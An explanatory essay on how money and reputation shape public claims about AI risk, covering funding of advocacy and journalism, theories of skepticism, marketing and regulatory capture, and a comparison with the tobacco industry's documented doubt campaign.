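# How money and reputation affect which claims about AI risk get heard

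## The stakes, the claims and the path to an audience

Many people who speak publicly about AI risk stand to gain or lose from what the public believes. Some own shares in AI companies, some live on grants from donors who fear the technology, and some have published forecasts they would hate to withdraw. *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025), an NBC News story, reported on subpoenas to at least seven critics of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In late 2025 OpenAI complained to NBC about the reporter. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reports that the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism paid the reporter, and that one of the center's funders, the Future of Life Institute, which warns about AI risks, appeared in the NBC story. NBC added a note disclosing the link.

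OpenAI objected to who had paid for the reporting, but not to the reporting itself. We can also ask how far OpenAI's own money, and the money of donors who pay for warnings, decides which claims about AI risk people hear.

### Three kinds of claim

Most public statements about AI risk are of three kinds, though many people mix them. Risk-focused speakers say that AI could cause severe harm, up to human extinction, and needs strong precautions. Optimists say that AI's benefits are large, its dangers manageable and heavy regulation costly. Skeptics say that people exaggerate AI's powers, and therefore its promised benefits or catastrophic risks. Skeptics dispute the view, shared by the other two groups, that AI is or soon will be very powerful.

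The division roughly fits what people post. For *AI discourse analyzed*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, an analyst collected some 400,000 recent posts from about 740 leading accounts on X, with up to 1,000 from each, used AI to summarize each account's views, and sorted the summaries into five groups. One group expects catastrophe, one doubts the whole technical approach, and two want either the fastest possible progress or freely available models. The fifth, which the analyst calls the Pragmatic Safety Establishment, thinks that good institutions and safeguards can make very capable AI safe, and it falls between the risk-focused and optimistic groups. The labels depend on an AI model's reading of the posts, so the analysis is better evidence that these positions exist than of how many people hold each.

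Sorting people by the words they use would work less well. Gage, in *The AI Factions*, a field guide to US politics on AI, lists four meanings of "safety": preventing extinction, preventing bias and discrimination, protecting children and, for the tech industry's right wing, regulatory capture in disguise. (Regulatory capture is regulation that comes to serve the regulated companies, or some of them, instead of the public.)

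No interest always goes with one kind of claim. When Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed to sell shares in October 2026, risk factors took up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 for its rival SpaceX, according to Ortutay (2026), *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. The section ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 when Meta went public, according to Mills (2026), *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. The dangers it listed included "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as quoted in Nolan (2026), *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

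The page count is weak evidence that warnings can help to sell shares. US law obliges a company to list such hazards, and its lawyers have reason to be thorough because shareholders find it harder to sue over a danger that the company disclosed. The founders' letter to prospective shareholders is better evidence. The founders chose to say in it that they had started the company largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers, and Ortutay notes that Anthropic presents the share sale itself as a step toward reducing the risks.

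The same AI company can express both alarm and optimism. Kaste recalled in *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh* that the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic both signed a public statement acknowledging a "risk of extinction from AI", and both went on building it. Critics of the companies can also make careers out of either warning or skepticism. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Eryk Salvaggio, a researcher and artist, writes and holds fellowships as a skeptic. Both may be sincere, and there is an audience for each.

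### Financial and reputational stakes

A financial stake is money that a speaker or outlet stands to gain or lose depending on which claims prevail. Shares are the clearest example. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified in May 2026 that his stake in the company was worth nearly $30 billion, according to AP's *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B* (2026). By Gage's account, he and Anna Brockman gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes strict AI rules. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. If the gift raised OpenAI's value by a tenth of one percent, Brockman's stake would gain more than the couple gave. This calculation indicates the size of the incentive but does not establish Brockman's motive.

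A grant is a smaller stake, but it may be someone's entire income. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) reports that the foundation Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has directed $336 million to research on alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. A researcher who lives on such a grant would be worse off if people generally concluded that alignment is easy or that powerful AI is far away.

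A reputational stake is the standing that a speaker would lose by changing a public position or being wrong in public. Soares has such a stake in his book, because its title (given in Kaste, 2025) would make it hard for him to retreat gracefully. A dated forecast also creates one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September 2026 that within six to twelve months AI could lead a swarm of agents capable of taking over the entire internet, so anyone can check his forecast by the autumn of 2027. Reputational and financial stakes can also merge. Nolan reported that Anthropic's filing lists Amodei's reputation among the things that could hurt investors.

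Money and reputation can also pull one person in opposite directions, so knowing someone's employer is not enough to predict what they will claim about AI risk. Seven current OpenAI employees gave more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC founded partly to counter the network that the company's president backs, according to Fearn (2026), in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*. Looser rules would presumably raise the value of any shares they hold. But Fearn describes the donors as researchers whose job is to study AI's risks, so their professional reputations give them a reason to take those risks seriously.

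### Four points between an argument and its audience

People can drop or amplify a claim at four points. Someone has to research it, and whoever holds it has to be free to say it. Then editors, advertisers and platforms have to pass it on, and listeners have to believe it.

Funders can shape research by choosing which questions to pay for, without interfering with the answers. O'Sullivan argues in the December 2025 essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that money and prestige have drawn young researchers toward superintelligence (AI that would surpass people at everything) and away from the harms that AI does now. Other donors can draw research the other way. In the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI commits $500 million to build a people-centered future for AI*, ten US foundations announced five years of grants for work on democracy, education, culture, labor and security.

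Contracts, lawyers and the people in the room all affect what a person may say. The nonprofits in the NBC story described OpenAI's subpoenas as intimidation. In *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, Salvaggio (2025) reports that people who raise doubts in AI policy meetings first apologize for sounding like skeptics, and that the apology seems to make them more credible. That is one participant's impression, but if he is right, people can hold back a view even when no one has forbidden it.

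Editors, advertisers and platforms control a claim's visibility, meaning how many people see it and how prominently, not whether they believe it. The Tarbell fellowships affect visibility by placing reporters who cover AI in newsrooms that, as Tani observes, are short of money. OpenAI's giving also affects it. *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI* (Tofel, 2026) reports that the company has become the leading corporate supporter of American journalism, with $25 million in cash to US newsrooms.

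Listeners then decide what to believe. Salvaggio thinks warnings of extinction have persuaded lawmakers and journalists more than skepticism has, because decades of science fiction prepared people for such warnings. NBC's added note also affected this step by giving readers a reason to discount the story, which stayed as visible as before.

A claim that drops out early leaves little trace. If nobody funds a study, no editor can reject it, and a scholar who later counts news stories will not see that it is missing.

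### Why an interest does not refute an argument

Rejecting a claim because of its source is a mistake philosophers call the genetic fallacy. If an executive with shares in an AI company publishes data showing that a proposed rule would delay new medicines, the shares do not affect whether the data are sound. The shares matter more when the executive offers only an assurance. The listener should then ask how much more likely the executive would be to give that assurance if it were true than if it were false. If the executive would give it nine times in ten either way, it is not evidence for or against the claim, and the listener's belief should not change.

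Financial and reputational interests harm a debate mostly by affecting which arguments reach the audience. Imagine a hundred equally sound arguments on each side of a question about AI. Each argument must get through research, then past its holder's employer, then past editors and platforms. Arguments on the better-funded side have an 80 percent chance at each stage, and those on the other side have a 60 percent chance. If the chances are independent, the audience hears 0.8³ × 100, or about 51 arguments, from the better-funded side and 0.6³ × 100, or about 22, from the other. Nobody has lied and every argument is sound, but a listener who takes the sample for a fair one will conclude that the arguments favor the better-funded side by more than two to one. The numbers are invented, but modest advantages do compound in this way.

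In his essay, O'Sullivan argues that talk of superintelligence has spread because a well-resourced movement gave it "money and access to power", and because it makes AI companies look indispensable and justifies their valuations. If he is right, people would hear a lot about superintelligence whether or not the danger was real. The amount of talk would then be poor evidence of danger, but his explanation wouldn't show that the danger isn't real. O'Sullivan writes that the fundamental question is "who benefits from making us believe" that such AI is coming. That is a different question from whether it is coming, and anyone deciding whether to prepare for it needs an answer to the second.

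He also has an argument about that. He writes that researchers have promised human-level AI "in a couple of decades" since the middle of the last century, and that the date has kept slipping. The strength of this argument doesn't depend on the forecasters' finances, and events can weaken it. In an October 2026 news report, Ortutay described increasingly powerful systems that "solve problems beyond human capacity".

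The same goes for the opposite dismissal, that warnings are only a bid for regulatory capture. Strict rules that burden smaller rivals could benefit Anthropic and still be needed.

Donors can influence which claims get heard even when every advocate is sincere, because they can support people who are already convinced. Salvaggio, who thinks the risk community is mistaken, says that it "is not full of cynics and frauds". New money may also narrow the range of arguments within a camp. Leicht writes in *The flood* that the fortunes of AI lab staff are now heading for safety advocacy in Washington, where only a handful of organizations can absorb the money. Leicht adds that most of them favor similar tactics and that they have "every incentive to guard their turf".

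### The camps in late 2026

In 2023 Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* grouped people mainly by what moved them, whether fear of the far future, alarm about present harms, revenue or national security. By 2026 the groups could also be compared by their funding. After the November midterm elections, in which AI-focused super PACs spent $72.3 million, Gage (2026), in the new edition of *The AI factions*, distinguished six camps. The Tech Right, which expects abundance from AI and wants one light federal law, gets money from the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and from the Brockmans. Meta pays for its own super PACs, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026). The AI Safety camp, which wants binding rules for the leading labs, relies on Anthropic, lab employees and Coefficient Giving, which manages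 the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Anthropic's gift, which Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reported as $20 million, had doubled by November. Technology fortunes therefore pay for much of both sides. AI Populists, who care chiefly about who controls AI, get money from teachers' unions, Democratic donors and people who work in the industry. The AI Ethics camp, concerned with bias and discrimination, spent nothing on the elections; the foundations behind Humanity AI probably come closest to its concerns. Gage found no campaign money behind the MAGA Populists, conservative voters hostile to data centers, or the Pragmatists, who work on the text of bills.

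### What each kind of evidence can establish

Listing people's financial and reputational stakes in AI risk is easy, but proving that those stakes changed what anyone heard is much harder. A theorist can use a model of a debate to show that a mechanism is possible, and perhaps under what conditions, but not that it operates in practice. Historians can use a company's internal papers to establish what executives knew and what they wanted the public to think, as they have with the tobacco industry. The tobacco papers cannot show whether AI executives intend anything similar.

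Researchers find associations when they compare sponsored with independent studies, count whom reporters quote, or check whether people's forecasts vary with their employer. If lab employees turn out to be more hopeful than outsiders, their salaries may have made them so, or the labs may have hired people who were already hopeful. Few such comparisons can show which explanation is right.

Spending records show who paid whom only where the law requires disclosure. Leading the Future's spokesman denies that the network or any affiliate ever received money from OpenAI, as distinct from Brockman. But Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that the director of Build American AI, an affiliated nonprofit that need not name its donors, told a reporter that OpenAI was one of four funders of his project. The public records cannot show which of them is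 right. The effects of the spending are even harder to establish. All ten candidates whom the AI Populists' super PACs opposed in November lost, but Gage cautions that most were Republicans in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats.

A case report, such as one about a company threatening an employee over a public warning, shows that this has happened at least once. Case reports are a poor guide to how often it happens, because the people under the strictest agreements are the least likely to talk to a reporter.

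Only experiments give firm evidence of cause. If a researcher decides at random which readers see a note about an author's funding, any reliable difference in trust between those who see it and those who don't comes from the note. Researchers can test a platform in much the same way, using accounts that differ in a single respect. But the experiments are artificial, since subjects usually read one short message from a stranger and answer questions about it minutes later.

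## Theories of how interests shape a debate

Which evidence to look for depends on how we think interests affect a debate. People who profit from AI may spread doubt about its dangers. They may instead play up the dangers to advertise their products or win rules that favor them. Or sponsors may mislead nobody and simply fund honest research that happens to suit them.

### Politicized skepticism

Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, asked in *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool* (2018) whether people with money at stake could exploit doubt about superintelligence as tobacco companies once exploited doubt that smoking causes cancer. The tobacco companies insisted that the science was unsettled to delay regulation of cigarettes. Baum saw similar conditions in AI. Large corporations were trying to build AI that could reason about any subject, and if it made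 money they would want to protect it from regulation. Many computer scientists were already skeptical about superintelligence, so the corporations would not have to create the doubt themselves.

Baum distinguishes intellectual skepticism, which people voice to understand a question better, from politicized skepticism, which they voice in public to achieve something else, such as a delay in regulation. Two people can therefore say the same thing about superintelligence while only one of them is politicizing it. The distinction is hard to apply because it depends on the speaker's motives, which outsiders rarely know. Baum also notes that a speaker may have both motives at once.

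Baum's own examples show how hard it is to establish motives. Britain's Science Research Council sharply cut its support for AI in 1973 after a critical report, and Baum thought some AI researchers played down superintelligence to protect their field from similar embarrassment. He suspected the psychologist Steven Pinker of dismissing the danger because it did not fit a broader story of human progress, but knew of no documents about Pinker's motives. When Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg dismissed the danger, one observer guessed that he did not want people to think of computers as risky. Baum acknowledged that this might be conjecture.

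He concluded that people did sometimes use skepticism about superintelligence politically, but far less than they used skepticism about climate change. In a survey he cites, only two of 45 projects working toward general AI dismissed the risks. He still expected the tactic to work very well if companies took it up, because the experts best placed to judge the danger are the people building the technology, as if tobacco agronomists had to decide whether tobacco causes cancer. Companies could also quote honest skeptics who had no ties to industry. And the uncertainty might never go away, because a full test of a dangerous superintelligence could itself cause the catastrophe.

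If Baum's worry is right, companies should voice more doubt, mainly about the risks, as AI becomes profitable and regulation gets closer, while he expected academics to question whether superintelligence is possible at all. That seems right about companies, since an executive who tells investors that AI will transform the economy can't easily tell Congress that powerful AI is impossible. In September 2026 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been the White House's AI czar until that March, said of fears that AI could harm people, "I think this is becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026). The remark fits Baum's prediction, since an investor was playing down the danger while others were asking for rules. But an investor who sincerely thought the fears were overblown would have said the same, so it is weak evidence of politicized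 skepticism.

The theory would be less plausible if executives who face regulation were no more dismissive of AI risk than computer scientists with nothing to lose from regulation, or if companies' private papers recorded the same doubts as their press releases. Baum gives the contrary example of ExxonMobil, whose scientists confirmed the science of climate change while its publicists professed skepticism.

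He also foresaw that companies might instead express concern about superintelligence to look responsible and so avoid regulation, much as polluters advertise their environmental efforts.

### Warnings as marketing

Nicolas Kayser-Bril, head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, thinks that AI companies use warnings about existential risk to serve their own interests. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026), he contrasts them with tobacco companies, whose executives asked for more evidence of present harm. AI executives instead talk about future catastrophe, which makes discrimination and faked videos look minor and lets the executives argue that only they can control what they have built. The warnings also advertise their products, since a product that could end civilization must be powerful.

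Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly about timing. US government documents from 2016 and European Commission documents from 2021 did not list the collapse of society among AI's risks. In March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them stopped work. In a speech that September, Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, repeated the words of the extinction statement that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed. She also praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States, and a few months later she pushed to weaken the Act.

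This sequence fits the marketing theory, but it has other explanations. ChatGPT came out four months before the call for a moratorium, and that alone gave politicians a reason to think about more powerful AI. The executives who kept building may have been insincere, or unwilling to stop while their rivals continued. Kayser-Bril himself doubts that executives agreed on a plan, and thinks it more likely that they noticed how well the story worked.

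In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI − not on AGI and Longtermist Abstractions*, his colleagues Müller and Spielkamp offer a reason why companies would find this story comfortable. They point out that extinction poses no threat to this year's profits, since either AI stays under control and the profits are safe, or it does not and profits no longer matter. A finding that a hiring program discriminates, by contrast, could bring a lawsuit next month. They also object to the arithmetic behind some warnings. If someone counts a trillion future lives, a one percent chance of extinction means an expected loss of ten billion lives. That is more than the number of people now alive, so no present harm can outweigh it. People may sincerely make this calculation and still help the companies. Müller and Spielkamp say they take long-term risks seriously, so their complaint is about the share of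 attention and money those risks get.

Critics can also advertise a technology without wanting to. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, calls this "criti-hype", a term that Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applies to talk of AI catastrophe. The critic, who need not have any link to the company, believes its claims about what its product can do but predicts disaster instead of paradise. Vinsel has since complained, according to the National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is*, that academics who decry the harms of technology often study the latest hyped inventions, which few people use yet, instead of the things that hurt people now. Scholars may do this because fashionable subjects help their careers, in which case they too have a reputational stake in the hype.

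O'Sullivan states the marketing theory more bluntly, writing that the loudest prophets of superintelligence are the people building it (quoted in Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?*). That is true of some of them, but Soares builds no AI and wants those who do to stop. The idea is also much older than the companies. Samuel Butler wrote about machines supplanting people in 1863, and the mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965 how machines might design increasingly intelligent machines. Marketing could at most explain why so many people have heard the idea lately.

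Another problem for the theory is that some investors object to the warnings. In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker complained on a podcast co-hosted by Sacks that Amodei was turning the public against AI and feeding opposition to data centers, and asked Amodei to present AI more positively (Kahn 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). If the warnings helped sell AI, investors would have little reason to object to them.

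A defender of the theory could reply that Anthropic gets the benefit while the whole industry bears the public's hostility. Anthropic's warnings don't seem to have hurt its revenue. Amodei put it at $7 billion a year in October 2025, and Kahn reports that Bloomberg put it at $65 billion the following August. But Kahn attributes the growth partly to demand for the company's coding tools, which programmers can judge by using them. Amodei told Baker that the public's distrust came mainly from AI companies' failure to deliver the benefits they had promised. He would naturally prefer that explanation, but it too implies that warnings have little effect either way on how people see AI.

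### Warnings as regulatory capture

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay saying he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). Sacks, then the AI czar, replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups.

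Regulation can help a large company because the cost of complying often depends little on a company's size. If audits and paperwork cost $10 million a year, a company with revenue of $10 billion spends 0.1 percent of its revenue on them, while one with revenue of $20 million spends half. If the rule drives small rivals out of business, the large company may gain more than it spends on complying, and its executives then have a reason to exaggerate the danger that justifies the rule.

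Clark called the accusation "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei answered it in detail in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). SB 53, a California law that Anthropic had supported, requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and exempts companies with revenue below $500 million. Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. Under such a law, the company with $20 million in the example is exempt, and only its large rival pays to comply. Amodei added that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so it would gain nothing by harming them. He also said that Anthropic had given up significant revenue by refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control. The refusal is some evidence that Anthropic will lose money for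 a principle, but little evidence of why it wants domestic rules.

A year later, the argument had shifted to where lawmakers should set the threshold for a "frontier" model. In October 2026, Sacks attacked a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill would treat a model as "frontier" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). Sacks says the leading models now take about 10²⁷, a hundred times as many (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). If a training run of that size costs $1 billion, a run at the proposed threshold costs about $10 million, which a well-funded startup could afford.

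Because computing keeps getting cheaper, a fixed limit on computation will cover more companies every year, whereas a revenue limit covers only companies that have grown large. This is a better argument than the charge of fear-mongering because it depends on the text of a bill and not on anyone's motives. The bill's supporters could also answer it by raising the limit or adding an exemption like California's.

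Sacks has also proposed a test of sincerity. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted to jointly slow the development of the most advanced models. According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Sacks told them to go ahead, but to stop asking for an antitrust exemption "so you can form a cartel". He also told them to drop their demand for an approval process that would override product liability, the law under which people can sue over defective products.

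Sincere and scheming companies could both ask for an agreement to slow down together, so the request does not distinguish them. A company that fears its own technology but expects others to continue would want an agreement because stopping alone would only leave it behind its rivals. Fear of AI does less to explain a request for protection from lawsuits. If Sacks has described that request fairly, it is better evidence for his theory than the request to slow down together.

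Some supporters of regulation also worry about capture. Noah (2026) argues in the left-leaning *New Republic* article *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* that the government must regulate AI but should not leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Kahn grants that large companies find it easier to comply with rules, and compares AI with restaurants. Big chains comply with food-safety law more easily than family businesses do, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, and few people would want to eat in them if there were no rules.

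Both sides have a financial interest in the debate. Sacks and Baker invest in technology companies, and strict rules could make those companies less valuable. Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic against Sacks. Hoffman belongs to a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic.

Regulatory capture also requires cooperative regulators, and Anthropic has so far had little success with the federal government. Semafor's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship repair tour in DC* reported in December 2025 that the company had broken with its rivals by seeking safety rules, and that the Trump administration saw it as a drag on the country's lead over China. Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) reports that when Amodei asked Congress for rules again a year later,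 his proposals were poorly received outside his own company. Anthropic's executives may therefore be sincere, or they may be trying to capture regulators and failing.

### Selection without dishonesty

Interests can also distort a debate in which everyone is honest. Holman and Bruner, in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, use the history of medicine and a mathematical model to argue that industry money can bias a whole field without corrupting any one researcher. They need to assume that researchers use different methods and that the field rewards merit. A sponsor funds researchers whose methods already tend to give results it likes. These researchers then publish more and train more students, who use the same methods.

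One of their cases concerns drugs meant to prevent heart failure. Researchers who measured irregular heartbeats found that the drugs worked well at reducing them. Later, researchers who counted deaths found that the drugs substantially increased them. Industry paid for studies of heartbeats but not of deaths.

Funding can change the balance of published findings even if nobody lies or changes a method. Suppose that 100 labs each publish one study of whether a kind of AI system causes harm. Fifty use a method that finds harm 80 percent of the time, and fifty use a method that finds it 30 percent of the time. The first group produces 40 findings of harm and the second 15, so 55 of the 100 studies find harm. If a sponsor then pays the second group to triple its output, that group publishes 150 studies, 45 of which find harm. The total becomes 85 of 200 studies, or 42.5 percent, so most studies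 no longer find harm.

A donor who fears AI can do the same in the other direction. Had the extra money gone to the labs that use the first method, 135 of 200 studies would have found harm, or 67.5 percent. The original 55 percent wasn't necessarily right either, because it depended on how many labs happened to use each method. To find the truth, someone has to work out which method is better, as doctors did when they compared heartbeats with deaths. A reader who sorts the studies by method is harder to fool, because the share that finds harm stays at 80 percent for one method and 30 percent for the other, whoever pays.

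Holman and Bruner warn that independent funding can make the bias worse unless it comes with further restrictions. The example suggests one way this could happen. Suppose a public agency pays for 100 more studies and awards them according to past publications. The sponsor's favorites have published three-quarters of the existing studies, so they get 75 of the new ones. The share of studies that find harm stays at 42.5 percent, but a third of all the studies now have an independent funder, and readers who distrusted the sponsored work have less reason to distrust the new studies.

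Sponsors can choose which topics to fund as well as which methods. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) describes how the tobacco industry supported Wilhelm Hueper, who established that asbestos causes lung cancer. His work helped cigarette makers because it gave people something else to blame for the disease. An AI company could likewise fund sound research on how terrorists might misuse AI, and so draw attention away from its own products' faults.

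Weatherall and colleagues modeled a cheaper tactic, in which a propagandist funds no research and only chooses which studies to pass on. Simulated scientists compare an old treatment that works half the time with a new one that works slightly more often, perhaps 55 percent of the time. The scientists do not know the new one is better and think it may be slightly worse. They run trials, share results and update their beliefs using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Simulated officials run no trials but hear from some of the scientists. The propagandist sends the officials every genuine study in which the new treatment happened to do badly.

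Suppose that in one round 20 scientists each try the new treatment ten times. By bad luck, about 26 percent of them, or five, will see it work less than half the time. An official who hears directly from five scientists typically gets evidence that multiplies the odds in favor of the new treatment by about 2.7, but the five unlucky studies from the propagandist divide those odds by about 21. An official who started out thinking the new treatment had a 25 percent chance of being better will now put that chance at about 4 percent. In many of the simulations, the scientists correctly concluded that the new treatment was better while the officials became nearly certain that it was not.

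The tactic fails when there are few misleading studies to pass on. If each scientist in the example ran 1,000 trials instead of ten, fewer than one study in a thousand would point the wrong way. Officials also do better when they listen to more scientists. Adding scientists to the field does not help officials who still listen to only a few, because the new scientists also produce some studies that are misleading by chance. Journalists can accidentally have some of the same effect as the propagandist. When a simulated reporter always passed on one study from each side, the officials still moved toward the truth, but much more slowly than when they saw every study.

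These results apply better to some questions about AI than to others. Researchers can run many studies of whether chatbots harm teenagers, for example, and the results will vary by chance, so an interested party can pick the ones that favor it. No one can study human extinction through repeated trials, so on that question the audience hears mainly arguments and forecasts, and a sponsor would have to select people by the views they already hold.

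### Where the theories disagree

Private documents would be the most useful evidence for distinguishing these explanations. If companies promote skepticism about AI risk for political ends, their staff should be more worried in private than their executives are in public. If companies use warnings as marketing or to win favorable rules, their staff should be less worried in private than their executives are in public. If sponsors only choose which honest people to support, private and public views should match.

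A company's reaction to binding rules also helps distinguish marketing from capture. An executive who warns about AI risk as advertising should prefer voluntary promises to a law that costs the company money, while one who wants capture should support the law and oppose exemptions for small rivals. Anthropic supported SB 53, a binding law with such an exemption, which fits neither theory well. Its support fits sincere worry, or a wish to look responsible without taking on much of a burden, since the law mainly requires companies to publish their protocols. Sacks would have a stronger case if lawmakers offered to raise the 10²⁵ limit and Anthropic objected.

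An important part of the marketing theory is true only if extinction warnings draw attention away from present harms, and experimenters have tested whether they do. The capture theory does not depend on the answer, because a company could use fear of deepfakes as easily as fear of extinction to win favorable rules.

The selection theory is easiest to test by following individuals. If interests change what people say, researchers who join an AI company or win a safety grant should shift their positions afterward. If sponsors select researchers for views they already hold, those views should stay the same, and only the amount of work on each side should change. Similarly, if selection is the whole explanation, the gap between sponsored and independent studies should disappear among those that use the same method.

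## Company documents and enforcement records from tobacco and crypto

Very few private papers from AI companies are public, but historians have had the tobacco industry's papers for about thirty years. The Industry Documents Library at the University of California, San Francisco, holds 14 million documents that tobacco companies wrote about their advertising, research and politics, so anyone can compare what executives told smokers with what they told each other. The cryptocurrency industry has no such archive, but regulators, leakers and reporters have found out who paid for some of the praise it received.

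### The cigarette makers' plan

In late 1953 two studies linking smoking to lung cancer were alarming smokers. On December 15, according to PBS's *A Council of War*, the heads of all but one of the major American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to decide what to do. They hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton and asked it for a campaign that was "entirely 'pro cigarette' in nature". In a memo nine days later, the firm called the link to cancer "a serious problem of public relations" and lamented that there was no way to "stop people from being interested in their health".

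Any tobacco company could have tried to win smokers from its competitors by advertising a safer cigarette, but the companies agreed not to. No company would claim that filters, toasting or extra length made its brand "less likely to cause you-know-what", in the words of a Hill & Knowlton memo that the D.C. Circuit quoted in *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009). The agreement made sense for all of them, because a smoker who learned that one brand was safer would also have learned that the others were dangerous.

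On January 4, 1954, the tobacco industry published a full-page advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in more than 400 newspapers with an estimated 43 million readers. *TIRC Announced* reprints the text. The sponsors, who included growers' and warehouse associations as well as cigarette companies, acknowledged that respectable doctors had done the recent experiments on mice. But they said that other eminent doctors had questioned the results, that the authorities did not agree on the cause of lung cancer, and that there was "no proof that cigarette smoking is one of the causes". They said they believed their products were "not injurious to health", accepted "an interest in people's health as a basic responsibility", and promised to pay for research under a scientist of "unimpeachable integrity".

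Few readers in 1954 could have seen much wrong with the tobacco industry's offer to pay for research. Some scientists did doubt the link between smoking and disease, and a responsible company would fund research. The industry set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research, to hand out the money. By 1963 the industry's own lawyers, Covington & Burling, were describing most of the committee's research as "diffuse" and "not designed to specifically test the anti-cigarette theory", according to Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*.

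In July 1963 Addison Yeaman, the general counsel of the cigarette company Brown & Williamson, wrote an internal memo about the Surgeon General's forthcoming report on smoking. PBS's *Addison Yeaman Memo* treats the memo as critical evidence that top executives knew of the dangers by the early 1960s. Yeaman wrote that the company was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug", but the company did not tell its customers that nicotine was addictive.

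The most famous document in the archive is a nine-page proposal from 1969, also from Brown & Williamson, whose writer said "Doubt is our product" and thought doubt was the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind. The rest of the file makes the line less clearly a confession, which is how people usually quote it. According to SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal*, the writer was probably a brand marketing supervisor planning advertisements for Kool cigarettes. He hoped that a public controversy would let the company "put across the real facts about smoking and health", and a neighboring document lists removing the "false conviction" that smoking causes lung cancer as one of the project's aims. The marketing staff may have believed this. The proposal is very good evidence that the company wanted to manufacture a controversy, but weaker evidence that its writer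 was lying.

In May 1972, Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying and publicity arm, wrote a memo to its president, Horace Kornegay, saying that the industry had used a single strategy for nearly twenty years to defend itself in the courts, in politics and in public opinion. *Creating Doubt About the Health Charge* quotes his description of it, "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". Panzer called the strategy brilliant, but thought it had only ever been a holding action.

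### How the method worked

The plan began with scientists because John Hill, the head of Hill & Knowlton, distrusted advertising. People knew that advertisers were self-interested but thought scientists were disinterested. The historian Brandt describes in *How a PR Firm Helped Establish America's Cigarette Century* how Hill's staff looked for scientists who doubted the link between smoking and cancer, disliked statistical methods or had another explanation for the disease.

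Much of the research the industry then paid for was real, like Hueper's work on asbestos. It harmed the debate only because none of that money went to studying cigarettes.

Other projects were dishonest from the start. The Department of Justice's *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States*, a brief to the Supreme Court that summarizes the trial judge's findings, describes research programs that company lawyers directed to get favorable results. The industry regularly cited the scientists in these programs as disinterested without mentioning who had paid them. For research on secondhand smoke, the companies set up a Center for Indoor Air Research in a manner meant "to 'hide' industry involvement", and its influential papers did not disclose the connection. Philip Morris and British American Tobacco also funded a body, run by a law firm, that presented itself as a learned society for indoor air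 quality. Reviewers with industry money were much more likely than others to conclude that passive smoking was harmless.

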